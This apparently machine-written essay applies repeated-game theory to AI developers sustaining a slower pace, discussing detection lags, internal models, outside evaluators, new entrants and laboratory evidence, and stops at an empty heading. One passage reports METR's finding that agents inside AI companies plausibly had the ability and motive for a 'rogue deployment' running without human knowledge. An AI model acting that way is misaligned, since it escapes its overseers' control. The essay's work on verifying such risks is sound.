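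A similar check might work on the benchmark jump. Suppose efficient training methods spread quickly, so two developers working at the same restrained pace usually measure similar gains in efficiency. Each could submit its private measurements to an auditor, who would publish only whether they matched. If mismatches occurred 5% of the time under restraint and 50% after a breach, the published result would be a public signal with the same p and q as before, and the critical discount factor under the grim trigger would again be 0.71.

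Nobody has shown that developers' measurements are correlated in this way. A company that made a real discovery alone would also fail the check, just as an honest firm in Green and Porter's cartel model suffers when demand falls. Competition law may also limit what rivals can tell each other, even through an auditor.

Simultaneous reporting is still the least demanding remedy for private evidence. The companies don't have to randomise, infer each other's beliefs or trust each other's word. However, they have to settle in advance what to report, when to report it and how large a mismatch counts as a breach, which takes them part of the way towards an agreement.

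## How much can rivals see when the strongest models stay internal?

An auditor who compares developers' reports can support restraint only if the reports cover the work that matters, and developers do much of that work on models outsiders never see. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he also said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If every developer only withheld new capabilities, the industry would look restrained from outside while its unreleased models improved as fast as before.

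An internal model is one that its developer has built and may be using but has not released. Rivals who judge one another only by releases cannot detect racing on internal models, so the chance q of a warning sign after a breach equals the chance p of a false alarm. In the running example, restraint with noisy evidence requires δ(1 + q − 2p) ≥ 1. When q = p, this becomes δ(1 − p) ≥ 1, which no discount factor δ below 1 can satisfy.

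### What internal models already do

Fudenberg and Koh's model with a detection lag assumes that a hidden AI model earns nothing and poses no danger until its developer deploys it. Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on both assumptions.

Anthropic's staff use unreleased models to help build the next ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the most capable internal model told METR they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with a model called Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers, which came partly from informal polls, as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even a much smaller gain would let a developer extend a secret lead before its rivals learned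 of it.

Models may also be dangerous before release. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). A developer that believed this would have less reason to race in secret.

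The best measurement of the gap between public and internal progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training data, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Anthropic tracks its progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

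Someone who looked only at public models could have missed the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the public record was consistent with a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the pace of progress otherwise unchanged. That reading doesn't fit the record once the internal models are included.

METR's estimate is uncertain. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate real progress, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR puts the overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. Anthropic was also under no limit on its pace. But if a developer broke such a limit by moving at 1.9 times its rival's speed, and the rival noticed after 16 weeks, the developer would by then have gained a lead of about 14 weeks, measured at the rival's pace.

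### How late the news arrives

Sixteen weeks is a realistic delay, judging by the cases for which METR's reports allow a calculation:

| What was happening inside | When | Public report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at four companies posed a possible risk of rogue deployment | February to March 2026 | 19 May | 7 to 15 weeks |
| Anthropic's models may have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research | By 15 July | 5 November | 16 weeks |
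| Anthropic finished training "Model 2" | July | 5 November | 14 to 18 weeks |
| Anthropic finished training "Model 3" | August to September | 5 November | 5 to 14 weeks |
| Anthropic finished training "Model 4" | September to October | 5 November | 1 to 9 weeks |

The second row comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The numbered names are codenames that Anthropic gave METR, and all three models were still unreleased when the report came out.

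These cases probably understate the usual delay. Outsiders know about them because a company let an evaluator in and the evaluator published its findings, so the table leaves out any model that is still undisclosed. For the three numbered models, the delays also run from the end of training, which may not be when staff began using them.

A developer can also announce a model without releasing it generally. Anthropic called Claude Mythos "too dangerous" to release, a description The Decoder considers partly a publicity tactic. Rivals knew that Mythos existed and roughly what it could do, but they could not tell from the decision to withhold it whether Anthropic had slowed its research.

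### What outsiders can observe

Rivals do not have to wait for an evaluator. They can watch data centres, job advertisements and test results, and they hear rumours. The delays below are rough judgements, not measurements:

| Evidence | Delay | Main source of error | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and their power supply | Often visible before they open | Several companies may share a site | Whether the machines serve customers or train models |
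| Chip purchases | Months, through company accounts | Rented and stockpiled chips | Better methods on the same chips |
| Hiring | Weeks to months | Staff move for many reasons | Research done by AI systems |
| Benchmark results | Until release | Tests that are too easy or too familiar | Internal models |
| Leaks | Unpredictable | Rumours and selective leaking | Whatever insiders keep to themselves |
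| Incident reports | Days to months | Accidents may reflect bad luck or weak safeguards | Racing that causes no accident |

Computing power is the easiest of these to observe because data centres are large and take a long time to build. A rival that is not adding chips cannot expand its training runs indefinitely. But a rival tracking only computing power would have missed Anthropic's acceleration. METR was confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered that figure very uncertain.

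Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability from the same computing power, leaves little trace outside the company. Developers could therefore keep to a cap on training compute while capability grew faster. Rivals who wanted to limit the pace of capability growth would have to measure capability directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), reports that this is becoming difficult even for public models.

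Developers' own reports give rivals some information about internal models, but a rival would be unwise to rely on them. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, the company put its central estimate just below two but said it was plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public statement left out this uncertainty, which a rival deciding whether to keep holding back would have wanted to know about.

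### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposed a more direct remedy on 12 September 2026 (date confirmed in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of permanent access that Anthropic promised that month. The evaluators would examine the training process as well as finished models, check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls this access the key step for verifying any commitment to a slower pace and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Altman said that OpenAI would also grant such access.

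Anthropic began to carry out its promise within five weeks. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, but the company may remove customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. METR may publicly object to a removal.

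UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR as the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

In mid-October, OpenAI had promised a matching step but not yet taken it. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had joined Anthropic in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. An auditor who visits occasionally might see less than METR's team.

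Mutual restraint requires evaluators on both sides. If METR can see Anthropic's internal work but nobody can see OpenAI's, only OpenAI can detect and punish a breach by the other. OpenAI then has little to lose by racing in secret, and Anthropic has little reason to hold back. Opening up first may still help by showing a rival the level of openness it would have to match.

METR's Frontier Risk Report came closer to the arrangement that restraint needs, because it covered four rivals at once. The companies let METR test internal models and review private evidence. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, they could decide which private evidence METR published but had no editorial control. METR's report was a pilot study of one period, though, and it examined the danger from AI agents, not whether any company had kept to a slower pace.

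Six people may also be too few. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Suppose a team can examine a random third of a company's projects each quarter and always recognises a breach in any project it examines. The team would take nine months on average to find a breach confined to one project. In the running example, that is quick enough if developers discount the future at a rate of 0.5 a year, but too slow at a rate of 2.

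Even full access does not guarantee a clear answer. METR wrote that much of the private evidence in its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. An evaluator would therefore sometimes raise a false alarm or miss a breach. A fixed limit would make the judgement easier, because without one an evaluator can report how fast a company is moving but not whether it has broken its commitment. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help.

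### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require some disclosure. Amodei describes the two American laws as transparency measures that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. The two laws' main provisions apply to companies with annual revenue of about $500 million or more, according to Lawfare.

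SB 53 deals with internal models most directly. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so rivals may never see them. SB 53 normally requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, while the RAISE Act requires them to do so within 72 hours.

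Reporting under the EU code depends more on release. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models by the time they place it on the European market. A model that stays inside the company does not trigger that deadline.

These duties may alert a government to danger, but they do little to sustain tacit restraint. They cover risks and accidents, and a company can race without having an accident. Confidential reports also go to officials, who cannot retaliate as a rival developer could. The reports would help more if the government could punish a breach itself or told every developer whether the others had kept to a limit. Amodei's June 2026 proposal would go further by requiring outside testing for risks including automated research. It would let the government block the deployment of a dangerous model,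 but a company could keep using a blocked model internally unless the law also covered internal use.

### Verification between states

A government is unlikely to give a rival state's inspectors the access that METR has at Anthropic. Amodei acknowledges that it would be hard to verify whether authoritarian governments were complying. In his November essay, he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Such a hotline could prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it would not show how fast either country was developing AI.

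Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, study how states could check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. They identify six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, so any estimate of how quickly they would detect a breach is speculative.

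If the six methods are independent, they can be strong together even if each is weak. Suppose each has a 10% chance of detecting a breach in any month. One method alone would take ten months on average, while all six together would have a 47% chance each month and take about two months. False alarms would also be more frequent. If each method produces one in 2% of months, the six together would produce at least one in about 11% of months. States would therefore need a way to investigate an alarm before they responded by racing.

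The calculation fails if a single weakness affects every method. Chip monitoring does not help at a site inspectors do not know about, and a whistleblower can report only what colleagues have not hidden. Most of these methods also track large-scale computing, so they miss algorithmic progress. Inspectors could confirm that a country had trained no model above an agreed size while its researchers, or their AI systems, learned to do more with smaller models.

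### When disclosure speeds up the race

Developers have a serious argument for keeping some of this evidence private. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its November assessment, saying it could accelerate other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

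The argument is plausible, since a training method that doubles one company's pace might do the same for its rivals. It also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, as McCandlish acknowledged. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to share. The terms for METR's embedded team are narrower, but the exception for model architecture could still cover some algorithmic progress.

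An evaluator could keep the evidence private and still tell rivals whether a company had stayed within its limit. Rivals would have to trust the evaluator, which is one reason Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company.

Measuring progress can itself do harm, because teams in the one-shot race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. News of rapid progress can also weaken restraint without revealing who is ahead. METR's assessment led many readers to expect advanced AI sooner, according to thezvi. Suppose two developers with a discount rate of 0.1 reconsider their pace once a year, and such news leads them to expect the contest to last one more year instead of two. Their discount factor falls from 0.55 to 0.33, below the 0.5 that restraint requires in the running example. The same news might convince them that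 the danger is greater than they thought, which would lower the payoff from joint racing and make restraint easier to sustain.

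## What do new entrants and short-lived players do to restraint?

Evaluators who work inside today's leading AI companies cannot see what a company founded next year will do. Fudenberg and Koh's models have two firms that compete throughout, but AI already has more than two competing developers. Others may enter, and some current ones may fail or be acquired.

### More developers from the start

In the textbook model of price competition, n firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and every customer buys from the cheapest firm. If they all charge the monopoly price, each earns 1/n of the monopoly profit. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole profit for one period. Under the grim trigger, the price then falls to zero and no firm earns anything. If the monopoly profit is 1, then T = 1, R = 1/n and P = 0, so the critical discount factor is 1 − 1/n.

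| Firms | Critical discount factor | Longest detection lag at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 years |
| 4 | 0.75 | 7 months |
| 8 | 0.875 | 3 months |

AI developers also compete for the same customers and investors, so a developer that breaches may take business from every rival that holds back. Suppose it gains 2 units for each such rival in the running example, while R stays at 3 and P at 1. T is then 5 with two developers, 9 with four and 17 with eight. These values give the same critical factors as in the table.

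But a developer with a slightly better model does not win every customer. Developers also do not have to divide a lower risk of disaster among themselves, as they do profit. If T stays at 5 regardless of the number of developers, the critical factor stays at 0.5.

Larger groups are also less likely to consist entirely of developers patient enough to sustain restraint. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of being patient enough, the chance that all of them are is 81% with two developers and 43% with eight. False alarms become more common too. If each innocent developer independently has a 2.5% chance of a suspicious jump in a given period, the chance of at least one jump in that period rises from 5% with two developers to 18% with eight.

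### Newcomers who arrive later

Suppose two developers are holding back, and newcomers arrive at a yearly rate e. The first arrival ends the benefit of restraint and leaves both developers with P from then on. Until then, they earn R − P more per year than they would from joint racing, which is worth (R − P)/(r + e) in total. A developer that cheats undetected for L years can expect an extra

(T − P)(1 − exp(−(r + e)L))/(r + e).

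Restraint is therefore worthwhile if

L ≤ ln((T − P)/(T − R))/(r + e).

Entry has the same effect as a higher discount rate, which alone sets the limit when nobody can enter. In the running example with r = 0.5, the longest tolerable lags are:

| Average wait for a newcomer | Entry rate e | Longest lag | Longest lag if racing keeps newcomers out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | 0 | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
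| One year | 1 | 0.46 years | 0.36 years |
| Four months | 3 | 0.20 years | 0.15 years |

METR's findings about Anthropic's July models took 16 weeks to become public. By the formula, restraint could survive that delay only if newcomers took about seven months or more to arrive, on average.

The last column of the table assumes that newcomers can catch up only while both developers hold back. A breach then brings the cheat a further benefit, because it removes the threat of entry. Vasconcelos (2008), in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*, finds a similar effect among firms that choose how much to produce. Two firms serve a growing market, and a third can join by paying a fixed cost. If the market's size is 100 in some period, each firm earns:

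- 12.5 if two firms collude fully
- 11.1 if two firms compete
- 8.3 if three firms collude fully

Just before the third firm is due to arrive, each of the other two would rather compete with one rival than collude with two. Competition makes the market less attractive to the newcomer, which delays its entry. The threat of competition therefore does not deter either firm from cheating at that point. Both can foresee this, which may prevent them from colluding earlier. Vasconcelos shows that this can happen even when all three firms could collude perfectly after entry. But if the market grows extremely fast, the firms can collude fully before and after the newcomer arrives.

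AI developers that slow down make it easier for others to catch up. If the leaders race, a newcomer with the same top speed never closes the gap. If they drop to half speed, a newcomer that is six months behind and moves at their old speed draws level in a year. If they stop completely, it needs only six months. A newcomer that relied on copying the leaders' latest models would take longer. The leaders may prefer sharing the market to racing if they think racing could end in disaster.

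Newcomers have reached the frontier before. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and by February 2025 its Grok 3 model was competing with the leading models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI had previewed its first reasoning model, o1. Both cases predate the much larger spending of 2026, so entry may now take longer. States can be newcomers too, as France was when it tested its first nuclear bomb in 1960.

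The wait also depends on how many newcomers are trying. If each project takes 20 months on average and four run independently, the first arrives after about five months on average. In that case, e is 2.4 and the longest tolerable lag is about 12 weeks, which is shorter than METR's 16 weeks.

### Punishing or absorbing a newcomer

Established firms can try to keep a newcomer out or bring it into their arrangement. Vasconcelos describes a 1989 model by Joseph Harrington in which established firms threaten newcomers with severe punishments of the kind Abreu devised, to make entry unprofitable. Friedman and Thisse (1994), in *Sustainable collusion in oligopoly with free entry*, propose admitting the newcomer gradually. At first it earns only slightly more than it would in open competition, and its output then grows until it is a full partner.

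Cartels have jointly punished new entrants in the past. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2016) cites British shipping cartels that cut prices together around 1900 when newcomers appeared, especially newcomers with little money. A cartel of American steel rail producers did the same in 1897, and firms that had entered the industry quickly retreated.

AI companies could also cut the prices of their existing models. This would deprive a newcomer of revenue without advancing the frontier, so it would be safer than resuming the race. It would work poorly against a newcomer backed by a government or a very rich investor. The newcomer could also complain to competition authorities, which is one reason Vasconcelos expects colluding firms to let newcomers join.

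Driving out one newcomer may also achieve little if another soon replaces it. Shalem, Spiegel and Stahl (2011), in *A Dynamic Model of Predation*, find that a dominant firm drives out a weak rival in equilibrium only if it also commits to deterring all later entrants. Wiseman points out that a newcomer might risk a price war against one established firm but not against several, so established firms have a reason to keep one another in business.

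In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a newcomer could race to catch up without adding to the danger and then pace, but the leaders would lose profit. If a rival's progress lowers a leader's profit at the rate β = 1, the leader's profit is 39% lower when a rival closes a gap of half a unit than when the gap remains.

If half of the newcomers in the four-project example joined in restraint after catching up, the rate at which newcomers end restraint would fall from 2.4 to 1.2, and the longest tolerable lag would rise from 12 weeks to 21. Restraint could then survive METR's 16-week delay, although this calculation ignores the profit that established developers would lose to the newcomers that join.

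Some newcomers may refuse to slow down no matter what the leaders offer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that pauses to work on safety while a follower races on. In the baseline, the follower is half as effective as the leader at safety work, and the chance of catastrophe is 94% if it completes its race. That chance falls to 62% if the follower is as effective as the leader, and to 47% if the baseline follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they suggest that leaders should share safety research even with developers they cannot restrain.

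### Developers that do not expect to last

*Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) studies what happens when some players care only about the present round. A short-run player knows what happened in earlier rounds but always chooses what is best for it in the current one. In a prisoner's dilemma where both players choose at the same time, it therefore cheats in every round. A long-run opponent expects this and cheats too, however patient it is.

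Cooperation is possible if the short-run player moves first. Suppose a start-up, the short-run player, commits to a pace and an established developer can respond before either earns anything. In the running example, the start-up gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if it races and the established developer races in reply, so the start-up holds back. The established developer could then race and get 5, but later start-ups would see this and race too, leaving it with 1 per round. The established developer therefore also holds back if its discount factor is at least 0.5.

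A start-up would be in this position if it had to announce large training runs in advance. If it could train in secret, it would be playing the simultaneous game, where it always races.

Short-run players also will not carry out a punishment that lowers their own immediate payoff. In one of Fudenberg and colleagues' examples, a player could hold its long-run opponent to a payoff of −2 per round, but only by choosing an action that is always bad for itself. A short-run player would never choose that action, so the opponent can always secure 0. Patient long-run players can still sustain many outcomes if every short-run player makes its best immediate choice and the long-run players can see how the others randomise.

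Few companies are purely short-run players. With r at 0.1 and yearly periods, a start-up's discount factor falls below 0.5 only if its chance of failing within the year is more than about 45%. If rivals can respond within three months, that annual threshold rises to about 93%. Quick detection can therefore restrain even a fragile company as long as it has something to lose by racing, which isn't the case if it expects to run out of money whether or not its rivals hold back.

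A start-up that expects a larger company to buy it or hire its staff may race to produce an impressive result before the deal. Microsoft made a deal of this kind in March 2024, when it hired most of Inflection AI's staff nine months after the start-up had raised $1.3 billion. The buyer may have a longer horizon, but the money it pays will encourage other founders to race for similar deals.

### When patient firms fight

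The possibility of bankruptcy can also break restraint between large, patient firms. In Wiseman's model, firms' financial strength rises and falls at random, and any firm can start a price war that continues until it or its rivals go bankrupt. Suppose two firms share a market that would be just as profitable for one firm alone, and the stronger firm has a 70% chance of winning a price war. If the firms are patient enough, the losses during the war hardly matter, so the stronger firm can expect about 70% of all later profit, on average, if it fights.

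The weaker firm could offer 70% of the profit to avoid a fight. But once it became the stronger firm, it would want 70%, and the two shares add up to more than 100%. The firm that is ahead can foresee this, so it fights immediately. In this model, more patience can make restraint impossible, the opposite of what one would expect from the folk theorem.

Wiseman suggests that the result might apply to a new industry where entry requires a large capital investment, a description that fits frontier AI. But AI developers may have more to lose from a fight. If the fight had more than a 29% chance of ending in disaster, the stronger firm in the example would do better to keep the peace and take half the profit. Two companies with different products may also earn more together than either would alone.

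Adding firms has an irregular effect on collusion in this model. A group of a given size may be able to collude when a group with one more or one fewer member cannot.

### Leaders who leave

In 1992 the economist Michihiro Kandori proved a folk theorem for overlapping generations of players, each of whom leaves after a fixed time while the game continues.

In the running example, suppose each developer's chief executive serves for four years and cares only about those years, and the two companies change leaders two years apart. No later punishment can stop an executive from racing in the final year. But the rival can hold back during that year as a reward for earlier restraint. If the executive raced before the final year, the rival races until the executive leaves.

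An executive who follows this plan earns 3, 0, 3 and 5 in successive years. The second-year payoff is 0 because the rival's executive is leaving that year and takes their turn to race. An executive who cheats in the first year would instead earn 5, 1, 1 and 1. A yearly discount factor of 0.75 is enough to make the plan an equilibrium.

This would be a poor way to keep AI development safe, since one of the companies would race every second year. It would be better for departing leaders to keep a stake in their company. At a discount factor of 0.9, a breach gains the company 2 now and loses it 18 in later payoffs, so a departing executive would hold back if they valued those later payoffs at least one-ninth as much as present ones. Anthropic's founders planned to keep nearly all of their shares, so they have such a reason to care what happens after they leave.

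### Do computing costs keep the frontier small?

Few organisations could match the hundreds of billions of dollars that Anthropic and OpenAI have each committed to spend. Such costs reduce the number of possible newcomers and lower the entry rate.

High costs protect the leaders less during a slowdown than during a race, because newcomers only have to match existing capabilities, and the cost of doing so falls over time. Suppose better chips and methods halve the cost of reaching a given capability each year. A model that costs $10 billion to develop today would then cost $1.25 billion in three years. That would be enough to match the leaders if they had paused, but not if they had kept racing, because the frontier would have moved far beyond that model.

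Open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1, whose parameters anyone can download, reduce the cost further. A newcomer can start from one without paying for the original training, although it still needs computing power to run and improve the model.

A growing market also makes a fixed entry cost less of an obstacle. In Vasconcelos's model, the third firm always enters eventually if the cost is moderate. If profits doubled every year, a tenfold increase in the cost would postpone entry by only about 3.3 years. Computing costs may therefore give the leaders a limited time to slow down together.

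### Does restraint protect incumbents?

Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz as warning that government intervention could mainly protect established AI firms and their profits. But tacit restraint needs no licences or other legal barriers that could shut newcomers out. If the leaders let others catch up, restraint even shrinks their lead.

The objection has more force if established companies act together to drive newcomers out. Wiseman calls this "parallel exclusion" and argues that competition authorities should pay more attention to it. Authorities already see easy entry as a safeguard against tacit collusion. In 2002 a European court overturned the European Commission's ban on a merger between the tour operators Airtours and First Choice. According to Vasconcelos, one of the court's reasons was that newcomers could enter the market if the large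 operators restricted supply. Easy entry protects people who buy holidays, but it could also undo a slowdown in AI that made everyone safer.

How established developers treat a careful newcomer would give some evidence of their motives. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a newcomer that catches up and then keeps to the safe pace adds no danger, so companies that punished it would probably be protecting their profits. If it raced past the safety threshold, punishing it could benefit the public as well as the companies. Outsiders would need to know where the threshold was to tell these cases apart, and established developers would have an interest in placing it just beyond what newcomers could reach.

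## Do people cooperate when the theory says they can?

The conditions for restraint assume that each developer already expects the other to hold back. A developer holding back for the first time can't be sure of this, because its rival may plan to race whatever happens. So even when restraint is possible, it can be too risky to go first. Game theorists have used laboratory experiments to study which equilibrium players will reach, a question they call equilibrium selection.

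### The risk of going first

In the running example (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), suppose that A is choosing between the grim trigger and always racing, and believes that B has chosen one of the same two plans. If B always races, A loses 1 unit by playing the grim trigger, because it gets 0 instead of 1 in the first period and then races too. If B plays the grim trigger, A gains 2/(1 − δ) − 4 in total by playing it too instead of always racing. At δ = 0.6 this gain is also 1, so A should play the grim trigger if it thinks B is at least as likely to play it as to always race.

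Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, propose a stricter threshold than the critical discount factor for predicting cooperation. It is the discount factor at which this 50% confidence is enough:

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

In the running example, the critical discount factor is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.6. Between these values, restraint is an equilibrium, but A should try it only if it is more than 50% confident that B will also show restraint. At δ = 0.55, A needs 69% confidence. Above the threshold, the confidence A needs falls to 20% at δ = 0.75 and 6% at δ = 0.9.

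The sucker's payoff S affects this threshold but not the critical discount factor. If S fell to −5, as it might for a company with large computing bills, the threshold would rise to 0.8. Blonski and Spagnolo find in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* that, for a significant range of payoffs and discount factors, cooperation is an equilibrium but always the riskier choice in this sense.

Slow detection can put developers in that range. Suppose they discount the future at a yearly rate of 2 and would learn of a breach after 16 weeks. That was the delay before METR's findings about Anthropic's July models became public. Their discount factor over that delay is 0.54. Restraint is possible at that level, but each developer would have to be about 74% confident that the other would also show restraint before trying it.

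Additional rivals also make holding back riskier. If a single racing developer gives S to everyone who holds back, a developer with three rivals needs all three to cooperate. At δ = 0.6, it would have to be 79% confident that each of them will, assuming they decide independently. Martinez Martinez and Normann designed an experiment to isolate this effect by changing group size while keeping the critical discount factor the same.

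### What subjects did

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students at New York University play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After every round, a computer continued the game with a fixed probability, which served as the discount factor. Each student played between 23 and 77 games, with a new random partner for each. The payoffs T, P and S were fixed at 50, 25 and 12, while R was 32, 40 or 48.

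| Chance of another round | R | Critical discount factor | Strategic-risk threshold | Confidence needed to cooperate | Cooperated in first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | Never worthwhile | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 72% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 38% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 81% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 27% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 16% | 85% |

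These percentages cover all the games, but behaviour changed with practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared games that began in a session's first ten rounds with games that began after 110 rounds. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, the share of students who cooperated in a game's first round fell from 29% to 6%. Where it was an equilibrium but below the strategic-risk threshold, the share fell from 31% to 22%. Above the threshold, the share rose from 47% to 71%, although it fell in three of those nine sessions.

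If 22% of players begin by cooperating, two randomly matched players would both do so only about 5% of the time. At 71%, both players in a pair would cooperate at the start half the time, and all four in a group of four would do so a quarter of the time. Exceeding the threshold therefore makes mutual restraint much more likely, but still not a safe prediction.

Blonski and colleagues tested their threshold and found that it predicted cooperation well. In two of their treatments, the chance of another round was 0.75 and the critical discount factor was 0.5. Only the sucker's payoff differed, which put their threshold at 0.67 in one treatment and 0.9 in the other. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, the experiments showed that this payoff affects how much people cooperate, an effect the critical discount factor alone can't explain.

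The pattern also holds across a larger set of experiments. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016; journal version 2018), pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects from 15 papers. They conclude that most people cooperate only when cooperating is worthwhile even with considerable doubt about whether the other player will. Dal Bó, Fréchette or both co-wrote the papers that supplied 67% of the choices, but the main results also hold in the other researchers' data.

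### Mistakes without any doubt about the rival

Doubt about the other player doesn't fully explain why people depart from the theory. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told subjects that they were playing a computer that followed the grim trigger, and explained exactly how that strategy works. To earn the most on average, a subject should have cooperated in every round if the chance of another round was above 0.5, and in none if it was below. Only 1% to 3% of subjects did this in every game.

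Subjects cooperated more when the game was likely to last longer. In one group of students, first-round cooperation rose from 10% when the chance of another round was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7. But between 40% and 54% of subjects in each group cooperated at least once after they had triggered permanent punishment, when cooperating could only lose them money.

Many subjects also tried to guess the last round and defect in it. They had no basis for guessing, because the chance of the game ending was the same after every round, but they did this more often as they gained experience. An AI developer might similarly abandon restraint if it believed it could tell when research was about to become fully automated, even if its forecast was no better than its rival's.

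### Noise and leniency

In an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), a computer sometimes carried out the opposite of what a subject had chosen, so a defection might be a mistake. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, successful players tended not to retaliate after the first defection, and many tried to return to cooperation after punishing.

Much of this behaviour looked like tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's last move. Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in the noisy game, so its popularity is puzzling. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that a similar strategy, which can be an equilibrium, accounts for most of the evidence for tit-for-tat.

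Leniency makes noisy evidence more reliable. In the earlier benchmark example, a suspicious jump had a 5% chance of appearing in a period of restraint and a 50% chance after a breach. If the developers responded only to jumps in two successive periods, the chance of a response over any two periods would be 0.25% if both developers had shown restraint and 25% if one had raced in both periods. Two jumps in a row are therefore 100 times as likely after a two-period breach as under restraint, while a single jump is only ten times as likely after a breach. But a developer could race for a single period with little risk of punishment.

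Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) compared perfect, public and private monitoring in the same stage game. Subjects sustained cooperation under all three. When monitoring was noisy, they used more complex and more lenient strategies, which reduced the damage noise did to cooperation. This is encouraging, because restraint under private monitoring looked hard to achieve in theory.

Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, shows that above the strategic-risk threshold there is an equilibrium that holds even under imperfect monitoring. In this equilibrium, players cooperate after both have cooperated, defect after both have defected, and choose at random after their choices differed.

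### What talking changes

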